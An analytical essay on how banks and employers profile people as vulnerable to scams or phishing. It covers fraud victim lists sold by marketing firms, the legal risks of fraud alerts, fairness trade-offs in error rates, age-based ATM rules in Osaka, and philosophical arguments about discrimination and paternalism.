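Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training helps at all. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of a large company, 801 of the employees offered voluntary training clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 of those not offered it. The literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 355 people at a university, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than additional training in rules did. Better courses may therefore help, but an employer cannot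 assume that sending a high scorer on the usual course will solve the problem.

### How much a click reveals

The San Diego results also cast doubt on the scores themselves. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Staff received partly different sets of emails, so differences in their raw click totals would partly reflect which emails they received.

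Chance also affects who clicks repeatedly. 56% of employees clicked at least once, and 9.8% clicked three or more times. Based on the failure rates that Ho and colleagues report, about 5% would have clicked three or more times even if everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email. Some people do seem easier to fool, but many of the repeat clickers were probably just unlucky.

A single phishing test misses most of the people who will eventually click. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked. If the hospital system had restricted only those people, it would have missed about five-sixths of the staff who clicked during the study. Safeguards for all staff, such as sign-in methods that a fake website cannot copy, would avoid this problem.

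A restriction can still make sense for one person. Techzine gives the example of an employer that disabled all email links for one employee instead of ordering more training. The job didn't require clicking on links, so the employee lost little. The same restriction would seriously hamper a recruiter who opens applicants' portfolios all day.

Discipline is harder to justify because the results depend so much on luck and on the choice of email. UC San Diego Health promised staff that their results would not affect their employment. But Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which emails warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as training did. Threats are cheaper than courses, so some employers may prefer them. An employee who fears punishment, however, may hide a click on a real phishing email, which gives the attacker more time.

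### Protection that people choose

Some technology companies offer likely targets extra protection without reporting them to a manager. Apple notifies people when it detects signs that attackers have individually targeted them with mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell, often to governments. Typical targets are journalists, activists and politicians. Apple suggests Lockdown Mode, which blocks most message attachments and some web features, and the recipient decides whether to turn it on.

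Google's Advanced Protection Program is open to anyone who feels at risk. Members sign in with a passkey or a physical security key, and Google limits which outside apps can access their data. These measures make their accounts somewhat less convenient to use, but members can leave the program.

In both cases the person knows about the risk and chooses the response. Google doesn't need a vulnerability score, because members sign themselves up. Self-selection works less well for fraud. A journalist investigating a government may well expect it to spy on her, but a romance scam victim thinks he has met someone who loves him. Mr S in Jersey would probably not have signed up for extra protection while he was sending money to "Alice", though he might have done so a year earlier.

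### Lists of people who will pay

Fraudsters value the names of people who have already paid a fraudster, and some trade those names. Macromark, an American mailing-list broker, helped fraudulent mailers buy lists of potential victims and sell lists of their own victims to other mailers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Macromark Inc*, the company pleaded guilty and admitted that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million.

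Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, could find likely fraud victims who were not on any list of past victims. It collected records of who had bought from, donated to or replied to its clients, and used them to predict who would respond to the next mailing. Most of its clients were legitimate, but one small unit, which brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue, also served dozens of clients that its employees knew to be frauds. These clients sent letters promising the recipient a large prize, or a psychic's personal vision, for a fee.

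The department's charging document, *United States v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021), and its later accounts of the trial describe roughly this process:

1. A fraudulent client gave Epsilon its records of people who had responded to its letters.
2. Epsilon's model compared them with records from other clients, including charities with many elderly supporters, in a database covering 100 million American households.
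3. Epsilon sold the client the names and addresses of people who seemed likely to respond.
4. Epsilon used the fraudulent clients' data to build further lists, for other frauds and for honest businesses too.

A bank builds a vulnerability score in much the same way, by looking for people who resemble past victims. Epsilon's employees called such people "opportunity seekers".

From 2008 to 2017, the unit sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent schemes. The department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* describes one client that bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. The average loss was only about $109, but the scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of these people more than 20 times each. A bank that scored each payment separately would have had little reason to stop these small cheques. Someone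 could have used Epsilon's records to identify the repeat victims and warn them.

Epsilon accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. It agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, according to the department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. By September 2024, the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people. A jury convicted two former Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, who received prison sentences of 120 and 48 months. Konieczny's *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (2026) reports that both men have appealed and that the judges questioned the conspiracy case against the former business manager.

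KBM Group, another marketing company, did much the same between 2012 and 2018. When samples of one client's fake prize letters went round the office, a general manager replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." The email appears in the charging document, *United States v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021). KBM also settled, for $33.5 million for victims and an $8.5 million penalty, according to the department's case page, *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*.

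### Why a weak score is good enough for a fraudster

A vulnerability score can be too imprecise to justify holding a payment and still be very useful to a criminal. Suppose a fraudulent letter costs 50 cents to send and asks for a $20 fee, the amount in some of the letters KBM's clients sent. The scheme breaks even if 2.5% of recipients pay. The response rates below are invented:

| Who gets the letter | Share who pay | Cost of 10,000 letters | Money received | Profit |
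|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general public | 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| People a model picks out | 6% | $5,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |

On the second list, 94% of the people are false positives, but each one costs the fraudster only 50 cents. If a bank wrongly holds a payment, the customer might lose a house. The bank therefore needs a far more precise model than the fraudster does, and a score too imprecise for the bank to use could still help a fraudster if it leaked.

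These cases involve marketing data and don't show that criminals have obtained a bank's vulnerability scores, which remains only a fear. But a bank's list could be even more useful to criminals than Epsilon's, since it might cover recent bereavements and savings as well as past scams.

### Alerts as evidence against the bank

Even a bank that scores customers in good faith creates a record of what it suspected. During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, Gilfix and Gicqueau expect recorded alerts and review decisions to affect disputes over what a bank knew before it released a payment.

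Lawyers for victims and for banks both describe claims of this sort. Morgan & Morgan's *Can Banks Be Liable for Ignoring Fraud Warning Signs?*, a page aimed at potential clients, lists ignored alerts and missed escalation steps among the reasons to look into a case. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a firm that defends banks, describes a trend towards claims based on banks' obligations under the Bank Secrecy Act to monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

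The Jersey ombudsman reasoned similarly when he ordered HSBC to refund payments that followed the daughter's warning. But a phone call from a worried daughter is much stronger evidence than a vulnerability score. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, the model was wrong about 17 of every 18 people it flagged. A court hears only about the customer who lost money, so the flag can make it look as if the bank knew of the danger and ignored it. To judge what the bank knew, the court would need to hear how many other customers with the same flag came to no harm. American Banker's *Banks urged to 'shift left' to fight elder fraud* reports that banks usually discover a possible scam just as the customer tries to move the money, when they have little information.

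### Blocking too much or not looking

A bank that is liable for releasing payments it suspected has a reason to hold almost anything suspicious. American Banker's *States are holding banks more accountable for elder fraud* describes a state bill that would make that incentive much stronger. Banks would have to delay for at least three business days any transaction they suspected was financial abuse. They would not be liable for delaying or refusing it, but if they failed to act, they could face a penalty of up to $5,000 and owe up to three times the victim's loss.

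Suppose a customer wants to send $20,000, and holding the payment costs the bank $50 in staff time. Releasing a scam payment could cost the bank as much as $65,000. Even if only one victim in ten won that amount, the expected cost would be $6,500, and the bank would save money by holding any payment with more than a 0.8% chance of being a scam. The threshold was 2% in the earlier example of a £20,000 payment, which counted the customer's costs. The bank would therefore hold payments with between a 0.8% and 2% chance of being a scam, even though the customer would be better off making them without delay.

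The other way a bank can reduce the risk is to know or record less about which customers are vulnerable. In the earlier example, the model flagged 3,000 of the 5,000 customers who later became victims, and each of those 3,000 could cite the flag in court. The bank could have avoided this by never building the model. It could also raise the cut-off to produce fewer alerts, or tell staff to discuss doubts by telephone instead of writing them down. It is hard to know whether any bank does this, because a decision not to look for vulnerable customers leaves little evidence.

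The British reimbursement rules weaken this incentive. A bank generally has to share the cost of reimbursing an eligible victim whether or not it had flagged them, so it doesn't save money by not knowing who is vulnerable. But the rules don't discourage unnecessary holds.

### Credit, insurance and closed accounts

Flags could also affect decisions unrelated to any payment. Here the argument rests on incentives rather than on documented cases.

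The most direct temptation for a bank is to close flagged customers' accounts. The average flagged customer in the earlier example would lose about £130 a year to scams. If the bank had to reimburse half of that, it would save money by closing any flagged customer's current account that earned it less than about £65 a year. The customer would then have to find another bank, which would know less about their risk of being scammed.

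A lender might reason that someone who sends their savings to a scammer is less likely to repay a loan. An insurer might want a score that reflects early signs of dementia. Both could be right about the risk on average, but using the score this way would make life harder for the people it was meant to protect. Customers might also stop reporting scams if they thought doing so could get them refused a mortgage, and the bank would then have worse data for protecting them.

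The evidence that sensitive data spreads is stronger in other settings. Chicago's police put risk scores into arrest reports that other agencies could read, and Epsilon passed charities' data to people running fake prize draws.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest protection is to store vulnerability scores separately, so that only the fraud team can open them. This would keep a loan officer or a salesperson from looking up someone's score out of curiosity. But it would not stop misuse by people with permission to see the data, such as the employees who sold lists at Epsilon and KBM. It also would not hide the effects of a score. If the fraud team has held four of a customer's payments, colleagues may see the holds in the ordinary account history and guess that the customer has been scored as vulnerable.

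A purpose limit allows the institution to use the score only for protecting the person. UC San Diego Health's promise to its staff was one such limit, and data-protection law in Britain and the European Union restricts reuse of personal data more generally. The wording matters because if the permitted purpose is "preventing fraud losses", a bank can argue that closing a likely victim's account qualifies. That argument would be harder to make if the purpose were "helping the customer avoid fraud".

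Someone also has to enforce the limit. KBM's finance department found online complaints that one client was a scam, and its controller declined to approve credit for that client, delaying the supply of data. The general manager and a vice president persuaded the controller to approve it, and KBM went on to supply more than 100,000 names. The person who can refuse a new use of the data should not report to the people who would profit from that use.

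With an expiry date, a flag is deleted after a set time unless new evidence supports it. KnowBe4 does something similar by adding extra risk to new employees' scores for 90 days, or less if they behave securely. Expiry would help a customer whose risk rose after a bereavement and has since fallen. It would also leave fewer flags for a thief to steal.

However, deleting the original does not remove copies. A court shut down one of Epsilon's astrology clients in November 2014, and almost a year later an Epsilon employee was still offering to build a model from that client's victim list. Deletion can also remove useful information, since past victims are more likely to fall victim again. And a bank that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, so it may be unable to delete an alert when the customer wants it gone. The bank could move old flags to an archive that only its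 lawyers can open, but the customer's lawyers could still ask for them.

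## When does protective profiling become discrimination?

A bank can treat some groups unfairly even if it keeps its vulnerability scores secure and uses them only to protect customers. A flag brings both protection and a burden, so a bank can wrong a group by flagging its members too often or too rarely. If it flags too many older customers, they have to spend more time than other people explaining what they do with their money. If it flags too few young men, scammers will take money that a phone call from the bank might have saved. Chicago's model for predicting who would be shot also flagged too few people in every group except Black men, because it could not score at least half of the victims in those groups.

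Credit scoring is simpler in this respect. Almost everyone who applies for a loan wants a good score, so a lender that wrongly gives a group low scores clearly harms its members, although a loan that someone can't repay also does harm. With a vulnerability score, being flagged helps customers who are about to be scammed, but most others are better off left alone, and nobody knows in advance who will be scammed.

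Profiling can also protect some members of a group while burdening others. Suppose a bank flags 1,200 customers from one group, of whom 120 would have become victims and lost £2,300 each. In the earlier table of invented costs, a telephone call costs a genuine customer £20 and saves a quarter of a victim's loss, while a hold costs £200 and saves half. Calling all 1,200 customers would save the victims £69,000 and cost the others £21,600. Holding a payment from each would save £138,000 and cost £216,000. The group as a whole gains from the calls and loses from the holds, but even the calls inconvenience 1,080 people to reduce the losses of 120 others.

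### Osaka's rules for older people

Banks rarely publish how their models use a customer's age, but some Japanese rules state an age. In the most common type of phone scam in Osaka, a caller promises a refund, perhaps of medical costs, and talks the victim through steps at a cash machine that actually send the victim's money to the scammer.

Since August 2025, an Osaka ordinance has banned people aged 65 and over from talking on a mobile phone while using a cash machine. The Japan Times reports that the ban is the first of its kind in Japan and carries no penalty. Ryo Hamaoka, a prefectural official quoted in The Independent's *Japanese city to restrict how old people use ATMs*, hopes to make phone calls at cash machines a social taboo, as they already are on Japanese trains. Operators must put a notice on every machine. Osaka Prefecture acknowledges in its notes on the ordinance that operators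 cannot tell who is 65 or over, so customers have to decide for themselves whether the notice applies to them.

The same ordinance requires banks to cap cash-machine transfers at ¥100,000 a day for customers who are 70 or over, live in the prefecture, and have made no such transfer in the past three years. The cap took effect in October 2025, though banks whose systems weren't ready could take until March 2026. Capped customers may still be able to send more at a branch counter. The fee there is usually higher, and Osaka Prefecture lets each bank decide whether to reduce it. Customers can ask their bank to lift the cap, but the bank may agree only if it sees no risk of fraud, and each bank chooses how to judge that.

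The National Police Agency has considered a broader, nationwide limit. In March 2025, The Japan Times reported a plan to stop people aged 75 and over from withdrawing or transferring more than ¥300,000 a day at cash machines. Banks' voluntary ceiling for withdrawals was ¥500,000. The police were considering exceptions for people who run their own businesses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Going This Far"*, but the reported plan did not exempt people who regularly moved large sums.

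The plan has not become law. At the end of May 2026, the police were still studying low limits for older people and surveying how fraud victims had used cash machines, according to a progress report from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2026). The Secretariat's outline of draft emergency measures against fraud doesn't include an age-based limit.

### Is it wrong to generalise about older people?

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defends accurate generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that nobody can avoid generalising. Even a cashier who questions a customer in person relies on signs such as nervousness, which accompany some scams but also many innocent payments. He also argues that a generalisation need not be true of most members of a group. Most pit bulls never attack anyone, but a rule about pit bulls can still be reasonable if they are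 more dangerous than other dogs.

Osaka's age limit had a sound basis by this standard. The prefecture chose 65 because about 85% of the victims of these scams in 2023 were at least that old. Roughly 28% of its 8.8 million people are 65 or over, so an older resident was about 15 times as likely as a younger one to be a recorded victim. Only about one in 1,000 older residents was a victim that year, but Schauer would not consider that alone an objection.

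A bigger difficulty is that the generalisation has become less accurate. According to the city of Sakai, the share of Osaka's victims aged 65 and over had fallen to about 71% by 2024, which reduces the ratio from 15 to about six. The city newsletter *Kōhō Moriguchi* (2026) gives a share of 52.7% for 2025, although this may be a national figure. If it holds for Osaka, the ratio is now about three. The number of younger victims in Osaka nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from about 400 to 770, and a rule for people over 65 does not protect them. Anyone who relies on Schauer's defence therefore has to keep checking the figures and adjust the age limit to match.

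Schauer also accepts that a society can have good reasons to give up an accurate generalisation, particularly one about race. Deborah Hellman, another American legal scholar, makes demeaning treatment the main question rather than accuracy. *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as worth less than others. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society, whatever the intention behind it. A head teacher may seat pupils by surname, but it is wrong to put the black pupils on one side of the room and the white pupils on the other, even if all the seats are equally good.

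Osaka's notice publicly forbids older people, and no one else, to take calls at cash machines. Yosuke Muranaka, who teaches administrative law at Kindai University, compared the rule to ordinances that keep minors out of amusement arcades at night, according to Qing Gui in China's *Global Times*. If people generally understand the ban as treating older adults like children, Hellman has a reason to object to it. Hamaoka's comparison with trains suggests an easy remedy. The taboo on calls there applies to every passenger, and a notice asking all customers to finish their calls before using the machine would likewise single nobody out.

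One 70-year-old may take the notice as an insult and another as a kindness. Hellman replies that the meaning of a practice is a matter of interpretation, and that people can be wrong about it, so whether customers feel insulted doesn't settle the question. This is fair in theory, but a bank still has to decide whose interpretation to follow. The account also has trouble explaining why secret profiling would be wrong. If a hidden model needlessly delayed Black customers' payments for years and nobody ever found out, the delays would still seem wrong, even though it is unclear what message they would have sent.

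Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) starts from the familiar complaint that someone was not treated as an individual. Eidelson thinks a bank can use statistics and still treat a customer as an individual, if it gives reasonable weight to its evidence of how the customer has chosen to live and doesn't judge the customer's choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose.

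A flat limit for everyone aged 75 or over does badly by this standard. An 80-year-old may have paid suppliers ¥400,000 at a time for decades, and the bank already has the records to prove it. Osaka's transfer cap does better because it depends more on a customer's habits than on age. A customer who regularly sends money by cash machine keeps the usual limit after turning 70.

A bank can meet Eidelson's standard of treating people as individuals only by looking at them more closely, and some customers would rather live with a crude age limit than have a bank study ten years of their spending to decide whether they deserve an exception. Eidelson requires a bank to use only evidence that is reasonably available, which excludes questioning a customer's neighbours. But as software gets cheaper, more information about a customer becomes reasonably available, and the standard may require surveillance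 that customers dislike more than the generalisation.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that harm matters more when it falls on people who already have less. On this view, an age-based flag has to be judged by weighing its benefits against its harms, as at the start of this section. If calls to older customers prevent losses that far outweigh the time and embarrassment involved, the policy may be acceptable even though some find it patronising, but putting holds on the same people may not be. His account also includes the losses of people the bank should have flagged but didn't, which get less attention in the other three writers' accounts.

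One objection to the harm account is that people can have a complaint even when they aren't harmed. Suppose a bank holds a payment only because the customer is 82, and the payment happens to be going to a scammer. The hold leaves the customer better off, but they might reasonably resent the bank's reason for it. A defender of the harm account can answer that the policy harms other customers of the same age, or that the bank deserves criticism for its attitude even though this hold harmed nobody. The second answer gives up part of the original complaint, which was about what the bank did to this customer.

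Age also differs from race or sex because anyone who lives long enough will be both young and old. Norman Daniels argues in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that treating people differently by age can therefore still treat them equally over a whole life. If a transfer cap applies to everybody from 70, everybody is free of it before that age and subject to it afterwards. The argument works only if the rule lasts, and it is weaker for people who were already 85 when their city introduced the cap, since they planned their affairs without knowing that restricted years would follow the unrestricted ones. It also can't justify a cap that does more harm than good, even if the cap eventually applies to everybody.

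### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

A bank may not be able to avoid these disputes by making its model equally accurate for every group, because there are several ways to define equal accuracy and a model usually can't meet all of them at once.

This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. The American statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that both statements can be true.

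With *b* for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate, as before, and *q* for precision:

false positive rate = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If two groups have different base rates but the same detection rate and precision, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 10,000 bank customers. In each group, the model finds 60% of the future victims, and 10% of the people it flags would have become victims.

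| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 1% |
| Future victims | 200 | 100 |
| Victims flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Others flagged | 1,080 | 540 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 11.0% | 5.5% |

At a precision of 10%, the bank wrongly flags nine people for every victim it finds. Group A has twice as many victims, so it also gets twice as many false flags. The groups have about the same number of non-victims, so someone who was never in danger is about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to Group A.

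Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions that people might want a score to meet:

- a score means the same thing in each group, so that of the people who score 0.2, 20% become victims;
- future victims have the same average score in each group;
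- people who will not become victims have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all of them only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly, and no bank's model comes close to perfect prediction.

The bank could equalise the false positive rates by ignoring about half of Group A's flags at random. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 5.5% and its precision would stay at 10%, but its detection rate would fall to about 30%. The bank would find only 59 of Group A's 200 victims instead of 120, so the group that scammers hit hardest would lose half its protection. Alternatively, the bank could improve the model for Group A until it found the same 120 victims while flagging only 5.5% of non-victims. Precision would then be about 18% in Group A and 10% in Group B. Group A's members would be better off than before, but the bank would have a weaker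 reason for each flag in Group B than in Group A.

The size of the problem depends on how much base rates really differ between groups. The FCA found fraud rates of 22% for Black adults and 14% for white adults. At those rates, a model with the same precision and detection rate for both groups would flag Black customers who were not going to be defrauded about 1.7 times as often as white customers who were not going to be defrauded. That ratio is for all fraud, and the ratio for authorised scams could be quite different.

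How much the difference matters depends on what the bank does with the flag. If the flag triggers a warning, the bank should mainly compare detection rates, because an unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds, while a victim who never gets one may lose thousands of pounds. Groups A and B have the same detection rate: 60% of the future victims in each group would get the warning.

When the system can block a payment, the false positive rate matters more. A customer in Group A who is in no danger has an 11% chance of having a payment blocked, twice the chance of a similar customer in Group B. In either group, a precision of 10% is too low to justify a block without evidence about the payment itself.

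Unequal false positive rates don't prove that a model has misjudged anyone. In the example, every flag has the same 10% chance of being correct, and the rates differ entirely because scammers deceive more people in Group A. But people in Group A may reasonably object that they are harmed twice, because they lose more money to scammers and also have more of their payments blocked.

### A blocked card, a surname and a credit score

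European cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a protected trait changed the outcome. Aržuolaitienė's *89-erių lietuvei išvykus į Rygą, bankas užblokavo kortelę* reports that Swedbank became suspicious and blocked an 89-year-old Lithuanian woman's card after she paid for shopping in Riga, in neighbouring Latvia. The incident raised the question of whether banks discriminate against older customers.

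A model that never considered her age could also have blocked her card. If she normally shopped only in Lithuania, several purchases abroad might look like a thief's, and the bank might have blocked a 40-year-old's card too. It would be different if the bank needed less evidence to block her card because she was 89. The bank can check this by rescoring the same purchases with only her age changed. If the result changes, age made the difference, and the bank has to justify using it.

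The Dutch bank ING lost a discrimination case over a rule that did not mention ethnic origin. Dutch banks must keep people on European sanctions lists out of the payment system. ING's software flagged payments containing a name that partly matched one on a list, and an employee then decided whether to block the payment and question the customer. PONT Data&Privacy's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) describes a man who transferred €100 to his own ING account and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the transfer and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. When the man phoned to ask why, ING wouldn't give a substantive answer, and it later blocked another transfer for the same reason. ING also blocked several payments by a woman whose husband had a non-Dutch-sounding surname, and admitted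 that it had wrongly asked her for the same details more than once.

The Netherlands' human rights board found indirect discrimination in both cases. Most of the names on the sanctions lists are not Dutch, so the matching mainly affected people of non-Dutch origin, even though ING had not selected foreign-sounding names. The bank argued that regulators would punish it severely if it let one forbidden payment through, and that it handled too many payments to investigate each match. The board accepted the bank's aim but found the harm disproportionate. It gave considerable weight to the bank's failure to explain itself, which had made the checks worse for the people affected.

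Sanctions checks do not protect the customer, so people with certain surnames get no benefit from the extra false positives they face. A bank that questions a group more often about scams may be able to defend the practice, but it needs evidence that it prevents more losses in that group. NICE Actimize's vulnerability score can use citizenship status, and a bank that enabled that input without checking whether it helped to find victims would be in much the same position as ING.

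A Finnish case from 2018 is closer to the philosophers' question about individuals. A company refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score based on factors including his age, gender, language and place of residence. The company had not assessed his own financial situation, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination on several grounds and gave the company six months to change the practice or pay €100,000.

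The man was young, spoke Finnish as his native language, and lived in a thinly populated area. According to Equinet, Kirsi Pimiä, then Finland's non-discrimination ombudsman, said the case showed that anybody can suffer discrimination. Finnish society does not generally look down on men or native Finnish speakers, so Hellman's account does not easily explain what was wrong. Eidelson's does, because the company judged the man by how other people had handled their money and ignored his own record. A bank would make a similar mistake if it decided that a 78-year-old woman was vulnerable from her age, sex and postcode, despite having thirty years of evidence that she managed her account carefully.

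### Age, behaviour or both

Rules that use behaviour can avoid some of these objections, and the Japanese examples allow a rough comparison.

| Basis | Example | Who gets caught needlessly | Who gets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | Osaka's phone ban from 65 | Any older person taking an ordinary call | Everyone under 65 |
| Age with behaviour | Osaka's transfer cap from 70 | Older people making a rare large transfer | Younger people, and older people who often use the machines |
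| Behaviour alone | Checks on large purchases of prepaid cards | Anyone buying a large gift | People who lose money in other ways |

A rule based only on age is easy to apply and understand, but a customer can do nothing to escape it. The phone ban also covers only spoken calls, as Osaka Prefecture confirmed when a member of the public asked about scammers who send instructions by chat message.

Adding behaviour to age makes the rule less of a burden, because customers who have made no cash-machine transfers in three years will probably not miss the service much. Their inactivity may not show that they are easy to deceive, but it selects people for whom *C* in the earlier formula for holds, the burden of having a genuine payment stopped, is low. A sudden transfer of ¥500,000 also looks stranger in an inactive account than in a busy one.

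The details of an age-based limit still affect who loses access to transfers. Nara's prefectural police list stricter limits that banks there introduced in 2023. Under one of these, customers aged 65 and over could not make any cash-machine transfer if they had not made one with their card in the past year. Someone who sends money to a grandchild every other New Year could still do so by cash machine under Osaka's rule, but not under this one.

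Osaka's rule on prepaid cards has no age limit. Scammers often tell victims to buy these cards and read out the codes, so shops must check with anyone who spends ¥50,000 or more on them at once. The prefecture gave two reasons for not setting an age limit: people of many ages fall for these scams, and a cashier can't reliably judge a customer's age by sight. The second reason applies equally to cash machines, where Osaka did set an age limit.

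Technology may remove the need for an age-based rule. Farm co-operatives in Osaka planned to fit about 300 cash machines with directional speakers by around September 2026. According to the city of Sakai, the speakers emit ultrasound when somebody stands at the machine, so that the person at the other end of a phone call hears noise or broken speech. The co-operatives cite the ban on older people's calls as part of the reason for installing the speakers, but they in effect ban calls by customers of any age. This spreads the burden equally and protects younger victims too, although it also disrupts some harmless calls.

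A national scheme that began on 9 November 2026 looks for behaviour much more closely connected to fraud. Police forces identify accounts that have received scam victims' money, and the National Police Agency passes the account details to 30 banks. Each bank then searches its records for other customers who have paid into those accounts and gives their details to the police, who contact them (FinWave Japan, 2026). The police expect this to find victims faster and more reliably than banks' ordinary monitoring.

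The scheme identifies customers who have already paid an account that a scammer has used, so it doesn't rely on age, sex or nationality. Its precision is likely to be far higher than that of any vulnerability score, although some of those payers may be accomplices or ordinary customers of a hijacked account. It also means that a bank hands customers' details to the police. The scheme can prevent a second payment but not the first, so a bank that wants to stop the first still has to predict who is at risk.

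### Does removing age help?

Many banks could delete age from such a prediction and flag almost the same people. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, 300 of them aged 70 or over, and 90% of the older customers and 5% of the younger ones receive a pension in their accounts. If the bank replaces "aged 70 or over" with "receives a pension", it will flag 270 older customers and 35 younger ones, so 89% of the people it flags will be 70 or over. Branch visits, a long-held account and an absence of mobile-phone bills can also indicate age, and a complex model can combine such clues without anyone intending it to. The same can happen with other traits. When Heller and colleagues left race out of their model for predicting shootings, the results hardly changed.

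If the bank used receipt of a pension instead of age, the objections to using age would largely remain. The bank would treat nearly the same people in the same way, and receiving a pension is little evidence of how a person has chosen to live. A recent run of payments to a new contact would be a better input, even if it were more common among older people, because it would be some evidence of what that customer was doing.

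Deleting age can also make a model worse for older people. Suppose customers make 10,000 transfers of £20,000 to new payees. Customers under 70 make 8,000 of these, of which 1% are scams, and older customers make 2,000, of which 4% are scams. A model without age data will give all 10,000 the average probability, 1.6%. In the earlier example, holding a payment of this size was worthwhile if the probability of a scam was above about 2%, so the model would hold none of these transfers, even though holding the older customers' transfers would be worthwhile.

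| Model | Transfers held | Scams among them | Genuine transfers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses age, 2% cut-off | 2,000, all from older customers | 80 | 1,920 |
| Ignores age, 2% cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores age, 1.5% cut-off | 10,000 | 160 | 9,840 |

At the same cut-off, the model that ignores age flags no transfers, which leaves 80 older victims unprotected. If the bank lowers the cut-off, it holds everyone's transfers and catches all 160 scams. That is 80 more than with the model that uses age, but it also delays 7,920 more genuine payments. A real model would have other information about each transfer, so the loss from ignoring age would probably be smaller.

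Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor suggest a compromise in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The bank trains its model with age included, then enters the same average age for everybody when it calculates their scores. Including age in training keeps the model from using a pension as a stand-in for age, so a pension raises the score only as far as it predicts scams among people of the same age. The method is easiest to apply to models in which each input adds separately to the score. It also removes from the scores any real difference in risk that comes with age, so older customers would again get less protection than an accurate prediction would give them.

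A bank has to compare detection and false positive rates for customers in their 30s and their 80s to find out which of these effects its model has, so it needs to know their ages even if the model never uses age. Banks have everyone's date of birth, so this check is easy. They often don't have a record of customers' ethnicity, and without one, a bank would have to ask a sample of customers for their ethnicity to make the same comparison between Black and white customers.

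## When does protection become paternalism?

Even if a bank treats every group alike, a customer can object that the money is theirs to spend. Most philosophers who write about paternalism give this objection great weight when it comes from a competent adult. They disagree about what to do when the adult is acting on a lie.

### The man on the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that nobody may coerce a competent adult merely for that adult's own good. But he allowed that an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this wouldn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

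The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this example into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepts soft paternalism, which interferes with a choice only because it may not be voluntary or informed. He rejects hard paternalism, which interferes with a voluntary and informed choice for the chooser's own good. He also lets the state stop someone briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. His standard of voluntariness rises when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse, so a decision to send one's savings to a stranger abroad would have to meet a high standard.

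This theory provides the best defence of stopping a scam payment. Mr S in Jersey wanted to send money to a woman called Alice who cared about him, but she did not exist. He never chose to give £24,000 to a criminal. If HSBC had stopped every payment, it would have gone against his instructions but not against what he was trying to do.

### After the warning

In Mill's bridge example, an official may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. Where there is time and the danger is uncertain, Mill says the official should only warn the man, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A bank can nearly always make time for a warning, because it controls when the payment leaves. The example therefore justifies pausing a payment to warn the customer, but it doesn't obviously justify blocking someone who has heard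 the warning and still wants to pay.

Many victims don't believe the warnings they hear. In April 2024, a woman in Singapore tried to send S$20,000 abroad, saying it was a loan to a friend. According to SingaporeLegalAdvice, five officers from her bank and the police called her at least five times, for more than half an hour each time, but she still sent the money. By the time she realised it was a scam, she had only S$600 left of her S$130,000.

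Feinberg discusses a similar problem in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), where a patient wants a drug that a doctor says will harm him. If the patient thinks the doctor has the facts wrong, he hasn't chosen to harm himself, so stopping him doesn't override a choice to do so. If he accepts that the drug is harmful and wants it anyway for the pleasure, stopping him is hard paternalism. The woman in Singapore resembles the patient in the first case. She knew what the police thought but still believed she was lending money to a friend.

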